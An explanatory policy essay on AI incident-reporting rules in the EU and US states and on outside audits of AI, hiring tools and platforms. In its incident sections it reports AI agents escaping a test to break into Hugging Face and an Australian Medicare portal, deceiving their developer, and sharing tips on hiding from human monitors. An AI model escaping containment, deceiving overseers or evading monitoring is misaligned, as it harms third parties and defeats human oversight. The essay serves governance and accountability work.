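When OpenAI emailed Services Australia in September 2026, no AI incident rule then in force required it to tell the agency anything. Those rules require reports to regulators, and only for events above a threshold. American federal law has no general rule of this kind. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the event also leaks personal data, matters to investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule. A bill in Congress would make companies report their models' attempts to evade human oversight. For now, the specific duties come from the EU and three US states.

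### Definitions and deadlines

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | A "serious incident" | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority | A "serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days |
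| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, to the emergency management agency and Attorney General | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours |

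Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

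The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that signs it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

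Article 73 covers high-risk systems, so it will matter only once the rules for those systems apply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as partly an early warning system. The accounting network RSM explains that, under the draft, an indirect link between the AI and the harm is enough to make an incident reportable. If the transcription tool dropped a "not", a doctor restarted warfarin and the patient had a serious bleed, the tool would have contributed to the harm even though a human wrote the prescription. But Article 73 has an exception for medical devices. Under the AI Act, their makers report only breaches of fundamental rights, and they report injuries under the device rules instead.

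SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes a death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

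Only the fourth can apply before anyone has come to harm. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It also covered a model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The final law replaced this definition with one close to California's, which is easier for developers that operate in both states but omits the wording most likely to cover an escaped agent.

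### The Hugging Face attack under the state laws

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights, with death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The conduct fits, because the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
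| Deception of the developer | Arguable |

The fourth row is a closer call than it looks. The agents were taking a hacking test that OpenAI had not designed to see whether they would deceive the company, and METR found plainly deceptive conduct by at least one agent. But to be reportable, the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that trying to cheat on a test does not show that. The German wiki may fit better, since agents there shared tips on hiding from human monitors. The developer judges the risk first, and if it decides that the risk was not materially higher, it files no report and the state has nothing to review.

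California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The attack would probably not qualify under the New York and Illinois laws either. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. Their cases include one in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

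SB 53 is about catastrophes, but it is also supposed to give the state early evidence that a developer's controls are failing. An agent that escapes its test, crosses the developer's network and attacks another company is such evidence, regardless of what it steals. The law can still reasonably ignore small accidents, such as a defaced wiki, because a state emergency office has little use for reports about them.

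### The Hugging Face attack under EU law

OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

The attack killed and injured nobody, which rules out the first of the four results in Article 3(49). Hugging Face is an important service for AI developers, but it probably isn't "critical infrastructure", and it recovered. The attack may have caused serious harm to property if property includes servers and data. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft guidance for high-risk systems considers how permanent the damage is. This also favours OpenAI, because Hugging Face could replace its credentials and repair its machines.

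The remaining ground is fundamental rights, which in the EU include data protection, so a leak of personal data could bring the attack within the definition. Two weeks after the attack began, Hugging Face was still working out whether it had exposed customers' or partners' data. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) therefore concluded in July that whether the attack qualified would depend on its consequences. The law firm also points out that EU data protection law, where it applies, already requires notice within 72 hours, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. That duty falls on the organisation that held the data, which may not know whose agent it was, whereas Article 55 is unusual in putting a duty on the model's developer.

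A court deciding whether companies must report cybersecurity breaches would start from Article 3(49) of the Act. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting these breaches, which seems to imply a duty to report them, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models count them as serious incidents. But Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding, and the Code can't widen the Act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the Code's stated purpose, which is to help companies meet existing obligations without extending them. OpenAI signed the Code, so it still has a good reason to follow it.

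In a Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the Act arguably didn't cover the attack. Both positions, though, make the duty depend on what the agent happened to damage. If two agents escape from the same test in the same way, and one reaches a server holding customers' addresses while the other reaches a server holding public software, only the first escape is likely to be reportable, even though the developer's failure is the same in both cases.

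A second dispute concerns whether the Act applies to unreleased models. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, bases a narrow reading on the Act's definitions. A "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research before market release, a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, and "placing on the market" means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. On this reading, OpenAI would have no duty to report damage caused by a model it never planned to sell, however serious the damage.

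The exemption may not apply here. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although MLex (2026) notes that it's unclear how that applies to a test that was supposed to stay contained. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would decide case by case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is outside the Act. The Act's recitals partly support this view, since they excuse purely internal use only if it isn't essential for providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Also, one of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial model.

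The broader reading is probably better, since an exemption for laboratory work is hard to justify once the work has led to a break-in on somebody else's servers. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, rightly said the Commission's case-by-case answer was "not enough for legal certainty".

The uncertainty already affects which reports the AI Office receives. OpenAI reported the wiki episode, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found it hard to fit under any of the Act's four results. OpenAI did not formally report the "RubyGems" case, named after a service that distributes open-source software, but the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI treated the cases differently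 because of a considered reading of the law or just because of the publicity each attracted.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, which it would already have known if the reporting duty worked well.

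### What the deadlines would have changed

The dates of OpenAI's two best-documented cases show what each deadline would have achieved if its definition had covered them.

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI recognised it on 20 July) | Medicare portal (OpenAI recorded it by 12 August) |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois: 72 hours | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach: 5 days | 25 July | 17 August |
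| California: 15 days | 4 August | 27 August |
| What OpenAI did | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Emailed the Australian agency on 10 September |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident publicly before any of the deadlines. In the Medicare case, even California's deadline would have required a report two weeks before the email. But no reporting period would have begun until OpenAI found the breach. The reports would also have gone to authorities in California, New York, Illinois or the EU, because none of these rules requires the developer to tell the victim. A regulator might have told the Australian government, but the deadlines don't guarantee that.

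### Outside the EU and the United States

Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers. They reviewed laws, guidance and strategies as of 30 July 2026 and coded each provision in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents.

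Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in all four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Incident reporting mostly uses channels set up under older rules, so the duty usually falls on whomever those rules already covered, such as a platform or a supervised firm. A bank might have to tell its financial regulator that a chatbot had failed, while the company that trained the model would not have to report the failure to anyone.

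This division of labour is partly sensible, because a small country can supervise its own banks much more easily than it can supervise a developer in San Francisco. But the bank, like the hospital in the transcription example, usually can't tell whether the fault lies in the model, and its regulator will see only cases from that country.

Australia may soon go further. After the Medicare breach, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the relevant one: the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This is weaker than the headline, since accepting it commits the government only to considering a requirement. The recommendation names misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, so a law that followed it could cover the Medicare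 case more clearly than existing laws do.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

The clearest definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA). Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

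The agencies define a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant actions that their operator did not instruct and that compromise the limits the operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit. The definition applies whether the agent was in development, testing or use, and whether or not it affected anyone outside the company. A "near miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

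The Hugging Face attack fits every part of the definition. OpenAI told the agents to hack test machines but did not tell them to leave the test or attack another company. The attack was significant, and it broke both the network restrictions and the obvious limits of the task. The Medicare breach also fits. In late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. That activity was at least a near miss and probably a control incident.

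An agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making a payment nobody authorised or moving a machine in a way it shouldn't. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker induces, such as by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. An operator would therefore have to know why its agent misbehaved before it could classify the event, and METR's investigation suggests that this can be hard. The transcription tool's dropped "not" also falls outside the definition, because the tool did a permitted task badly.

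The last three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. Australia missed the first, and none of the laws in the table requires it. The agencies also recommend that organisations set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Such a channel might have connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations sooner.

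The guidance has two parts of an enforceable duty, a trigger for reporting and recipients for the reports, but it has no sanction. Only the company can decide whether an incident meets the trigger. The agencies also left severity scores for future work, so "significant" has no agreed meaning yet, and two honest companies could reasonably disagree about which incidents qualify. Still, the trigger would be a reasonable model for a legislature that wanted one for agents.

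### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, proposes changing both the state and EU rules so that developers also report near misses, which no law in the table requires them to report, and incidents in training, testing and internal use.

Reporting every near miss separately could overwhelm a regulator. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of agent runs. If one run in a million produced a near miss, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and an office with five staff might miss an important one. Developers could instead report serious cases promptly and send a monthly list of minor ones, as American regulators allow for driverless cars. Hennis also points out that the EU's Code already requires developers to consider near misses when they identify risks and review their safety frameworks. Signatories therefore have to collect much of this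 information anyway, and most of the extra work is in sending it.

Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found no provision for adding up related events that are each too small to report. This gap may matter more than the omission of near misses. A regulator would learn a good deal from forty small escapes from one developer's tests, even if each was trivial.

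Requiring developers to report what happens in tests could lead them to test less. Good evaluators try to make models misbehave, so a developer that tests thoroughly will have more to report than one that barely tests, and the public or investors may take the higher number as a sign that the company is dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. SB 53's fourth category handles this problem reasonably well by excluding deception that the test was designed to provoke. A law could extend that exclusion to other behaviour but always require a report when an agent reaches a system outside the test.

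GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Outside investigators would have to read transcripts that may contain working methods for breaking into real companies, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Developers also worry that the investigators' conclusions will be used in court. The American rules on air accident reports offer a model for addressing that concern. The risk of leaks is harder to remove, but investigators could work on the developer's premises, as METR did, and publish only after the victims had repaired their systems. The burden seems modest if only a few incidents a year qualify.

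"More reliable agent attribution" would help a victim find out whose agent attacked it. HSF Kramer notes that when Hugging Face announced the break-in, it could not identify the model. Outside researchers linked the wiki to OpenAI partly through the agents' account names, an unreliable method. Agents could carry identifiers, but an agent evading detection may drop its identifier, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove it. Identifiers could also let websites track the people an agent works for. Attribution would therefore work better for agents that stray by accident than for those that somebody has deliberately set loose.

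The fifth recommendation, to specify what data developers must keep, may be the most valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic could search for old incidents only because they still had the records. The Code asks signatories to keep documents about a serious incident for at least five years, but this doesn't help if the developer deletes the transcript before anyone recognises the incident. Storage costs money, but a company that can afford to run billions of agent tasks can probably afford to keep text logs of the risky ones. Privacy is a stronger objection, because many logs contain customers' documents and conversations, and a large archive of them would attract thieves. It would make sense to start with internal tests, which involve few customer secrets and are where most of the known incidents began.

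### Safe harbours

GovAI's sixth recommendation is to test safe harbours that reward candid, early reports. Under the state laws, a developer has two reasons not to report an incident, since a report can start a scandal and can also amount to admitting a violation. SB 53 allows fines against a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, and an escape may well show that it did. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, similarly think New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting.

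California exempts incident reports from public records requests. In Europe, the Code states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also notes. Hennis thinks this helped OpenAI to report a borderline case. It may have, but the Code's statement doesn't stop a regulator from using the facts in a report.

A real safe harbour would offer more protection, as the American law on cyber incidents does. A version for AI could waive the fine for a breach if the developer reports it on time, includes everything it knows and repairs the fault. A report like Cruise's, which left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, would not qualify for the waiver.

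Critics can fairly say that a safe harbour would let a careless company escape penalties by filing a report. Limits like the aviation programme's, which exclude crimes and repeat violations, would reduce this risk. The protection should also not extend to lawsuits by victims, who never agreed to take part in a scheme for learning from incidents. Even with these limits, the benefit is uncertain. A pilot has a licence to protect, but a developer that expects no penalty for silence gains little from a promise of leniency, so a safe harbour probably needs a credible threat of penalties for failing to report. This uncertainty is a good reason to run a trial before writing a safe harbour into law.

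GovAI's last recommendation is that developers plan repairs, that somebody check them, and that the industry share the lessons. The engineer's warning after the Davis-Besse near miss shows what can happen when a company keeps such lessons to itself. But a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help somebody get another agent to escape, and it could reveal a developer's commercial secrets. Developers could first share the details among themselves and with the firms whose software failed, then publish a fuller account once the repairs are in place. OpenAI followed roughly this order with the flaws in Artifactory. Checking the repairs will require staff who understand them, and a regulator without such staff will file the plans and reports without being able to check the repairs.

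### Open models and ordinary products

GovAI's recommendations all concern frontier developers, but Matias and Zhang argue that New York should look well beyond those companies. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such an attack need not involve a frontier developer, and frontier developers might not see it.

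Matias and Zhang also doubt that the computing used to train a model is a good measure of its danger. A modest model with access to a company's bank account can do more harm than a powerful one that only answers questions. They would look at how independently an agent acts, where an organisation uses it and which tools it controls. They note that people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations.

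Since developers of open-weight models rarely see how people use their models, Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain. In the hospital example, the ward, the records company and the transcription firm would each have a duty, or at least an easy way, to report a fault. This is the only proposal in the debate that would cover the dropped negations.

The state laws cover perhaps a dozen companies, which employ lawyers to interpret them. Requiring every business that uses an AI agent to report incidents would also cover restaurants and dentists, who might not recognise an incident, and would produce huge numbers of reports about trivial mistakes. A more reasonable rule would require reports from organisations that use AI where a mistake can injure someone or cost them a lot of money, and make reporting voluntary for everyone else.

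Matias and Zhang also want common standards for incident reports. They add that training can give models an incentive to mislead the people who test or investigate them, and that no method yet reliably prevents this. Investigators who use AI to read millions of lines of transcripts, as METR had to, should therefore check a sample by hand.

The AI Incident Database has collected public reports since 2020, but it has no legal power to demand information. Its editors and volunteers work mostly from news stories, which anyone can submit. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. Because the database includes only incidents that become public, the 55% rise could come from more harm, more use of AI or more news coverage.

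Regulators can still learn something from the database about how to record incidents. In 2024 Kevin Paeth, Sean McGregor and colleagues reviewed more than 750 of its entries. They concluded that some uncertainty about the cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable, and that some events are hard to divide into separate incidents. If forty hospitals use the same faulty tool, for example, a database could list one incident or forty. An official system will have the same problem, so it should record the product and model version in every entry to let analysts group the reports either way.

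Public reporting also reveals some things that companies don't disclose, as it did with the wiki. But a wrong word in one patient's notes rarely makes the news. A nurse is much more likely to report the error if the records software has a report button. The button sends the summary, the instructions and the model's version number to the supplier, and a copy without the patient's name to a neutral body.

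## Legally required audits and the question of who pays the auditor

Most AI incident rules let the company decide whether an event was serious enough to report. Outside audits are meant to reduce reliance on the company's judgement. New York City has required them for some hiring software since July 2023, and the first yearly audits of large online platforms under EU law came out in late 2024. Under both laws, the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor.

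### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

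The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

Here is an invented example with 900 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 32 | 32% | 1.00 |
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.94 |
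| White women | 300 | 84 | 28% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.56 |

The tool selects 25.5% of women and 30.4% of men, a ratio of 0.84. The ratio by race alone is 0.86. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so both look acceptable. The problem appears only in the figures that combine sex and race, which the city sensibly requires.

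*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law creates no duty to act on a disparity, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.56 can keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite the figure from the employer's website in a claim.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision, or how the auditor should get access to the software. Many employers buy their tool from a vendor, whose audit may pool applicants from many customers. The pooled ratio can look acceptable even if the tool does badly at one firm with unusual applicants or settings. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list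 data reliability among the problems they met in collecting and analysing these audits. They work for a company that makes software for complying with the law.

### "Null compliance"

Employers published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the sample, and notices from 13.

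The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably use no such software. Others may use it but believe it falls outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that test. If it concludes that its recruiters make the decisions, it can choose not to publish anything, and outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or in breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

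Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons why the law did not apply to them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to catch employers that wrongly stayed silent. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review that called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little proactive enforcement and has agreed to most of the Comptroller's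 recommendations.

The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints can't fill this gap, because applicants who don't know that software screened them won't know to complain. A simple fix would be to require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, as would filing a false statement.

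### The EU's audits of large platforms

Companies have less room to opt out of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that need them. These are the ones with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act. The duties range from publishing a contact point to assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as risks to children or elections.

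The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty: positive, positive with comments (the platform complies but should improve something) or negative. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on a service negative, even if the service complies with all its other duties. In its response to its second audit, Google stressed that the accounting firm EY had found its five services compliant on 331 of 352 duties, or 94%.

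| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 21 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Positive conclusions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The counts of services come from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, and the percentages come from KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits. Wikipedia was the exception in the first round. In the second round, the pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

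Neither measure is very informative. Almost every service fails overall, so the overall opinion hardly distinguishes a careful platform from a careless one. The percentages give a missing contact point the same weight as a failure to protect children.

A deeper problem with the conclusions about systemic risk is that the auditors mostly checked procedures and paperwork, as Albert (2025) found after reading all nineteen first-round reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*. For example, a platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had an assessment. An auditor working this way on the hospital transcription tool would check that the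 supplier had a written policy on testing after updates, but might never ask how often the tool left out the word "not".

The auditors had no settled standard for an adequate risk assessment, so the platforms passed tests that they had largely defined themselves. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) likewise notes that some of the compliance benchmarks came from the platforms, though it considers the publication of those benchmarks useful. It would be unfair to blame the auditors for this, because an accounting firm is poorly placed to decide how much risk to an election is too much.

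Auditors have also avoided conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which did 17 of the first 19 audits, belong to an industry group that advises members to do this. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers on systemic risk because of the investigations, so the public got no independent opinion on the duties that most concerned the regulator. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

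FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ignored this advice. It gave X the only negative conclusions on systemic risk and reported, among other failures, that X had claimed to have an assessment of data-related risks but never produced it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

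X may have had other reasons for the change, and a critical auditor doesn't always lose the client. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), FTI also did Pornhub's latest audit and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The DSA bans fees that depend on the result, restricts other work for the same client and requires a new auditor after ten years. But it lets a platform replace its auditor after one year, so it would not have stopped X from switching because of the bad report.

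These audits will soon cover a frontier AI company. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, which brings its search function under the audit duty. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* also make DSA risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for examining AI systems within such services, although the AI Office can still investigate those systems under the AI Act.

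### Which AI systems need an outside assessor in the EU

For most of the listed high-risk uses, providers carry out the AI Act's conformity assessment themselves. Where the Act requires an outside assessment, the assessor is a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the rules for listed uses, and the *Digital Omnibus* rewrote the rules for products.

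| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | The provider may do it if it has fully applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, justice | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

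In the self-assessment procedure reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. Authorities can ask for the documents later, but no outsider has to see them before the product goes on sale.

AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment, but even then an outsider does not always examine it. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. The *Digital Omnibus* preserves that option, provided the manufacturer also follows standards or specifications covering the AI Act's requirements, so adding AI to a product does not by itself require assessment by a notified body.

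A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will therefore face different checks in New York and the EU. In New York, an outsider must calculate one narrow set of numbers, and the employer must publish them. In the EU, from December 2027, the provider will assess itself against much broader requirements, including data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

The transcription tool would probably get an outside assessment if it turned out to be high-risk, because EU law requires one for all but the lowest-risk medical software. The records company would choose and pay the notified body that does the assessment.

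For a small group of systems, the *Digital Omnibus* separates choosing the auditor from paying it. The AI Office supervises certain systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and those within very large platforms. If one of these needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and entrusts a notified body to act on its behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but it can't choose a lenient one.

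### What happened when plants could not choose their auditors

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, mostly textile factories. They assigned about half at random to a new system:

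1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

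The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit cost more than that at most plants, so many auditors presumably invented some of the readings.

The repeat measurements support this suspicion. For soot and other particles in the air, auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that is compliant but not suspiciously low. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range.

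Under the old system, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings across all pollutants. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The average reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the readings from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

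The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Gujarat already recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and threatened to disqualify dishonest auditors, but these safeguards had clearly not been enough.

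The regulator's power to punish the plants probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of them, so an honest report could lead to a heavy penalty for a dirty plant. An honest audit might change much less at an AI company that faces no penalty.

### Financial auditors after Enron

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made four main changes:

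- Independent directors on the board's audit committee, instead of the managers, hire the auditor and set its pay.
- The auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee.

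The company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported a rule requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress left it out. They knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. The EU went further in 2014 and generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. Gujarat's three-year limit gives reason not to expect too much from rotation, since a firm that must leave one client still wants a reputation for leniency when it seeks the next.

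The PCAOB's inspections resemble Gujarat's repeat measurements, and some evidence suggests that they help even without central payment. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them and others in countries that did not. Clients paid the auditors in both groups. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. However, the countries were not chosen at random and may have differed in other ways.

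### What this implies for AI audits

The systems divide control over the auditor very differently:

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Nobody routinely |
| DSA | Platform | Platform | Nobody routinely |
| AI Act, most notified bodies | Provider | Provider | National authorities |
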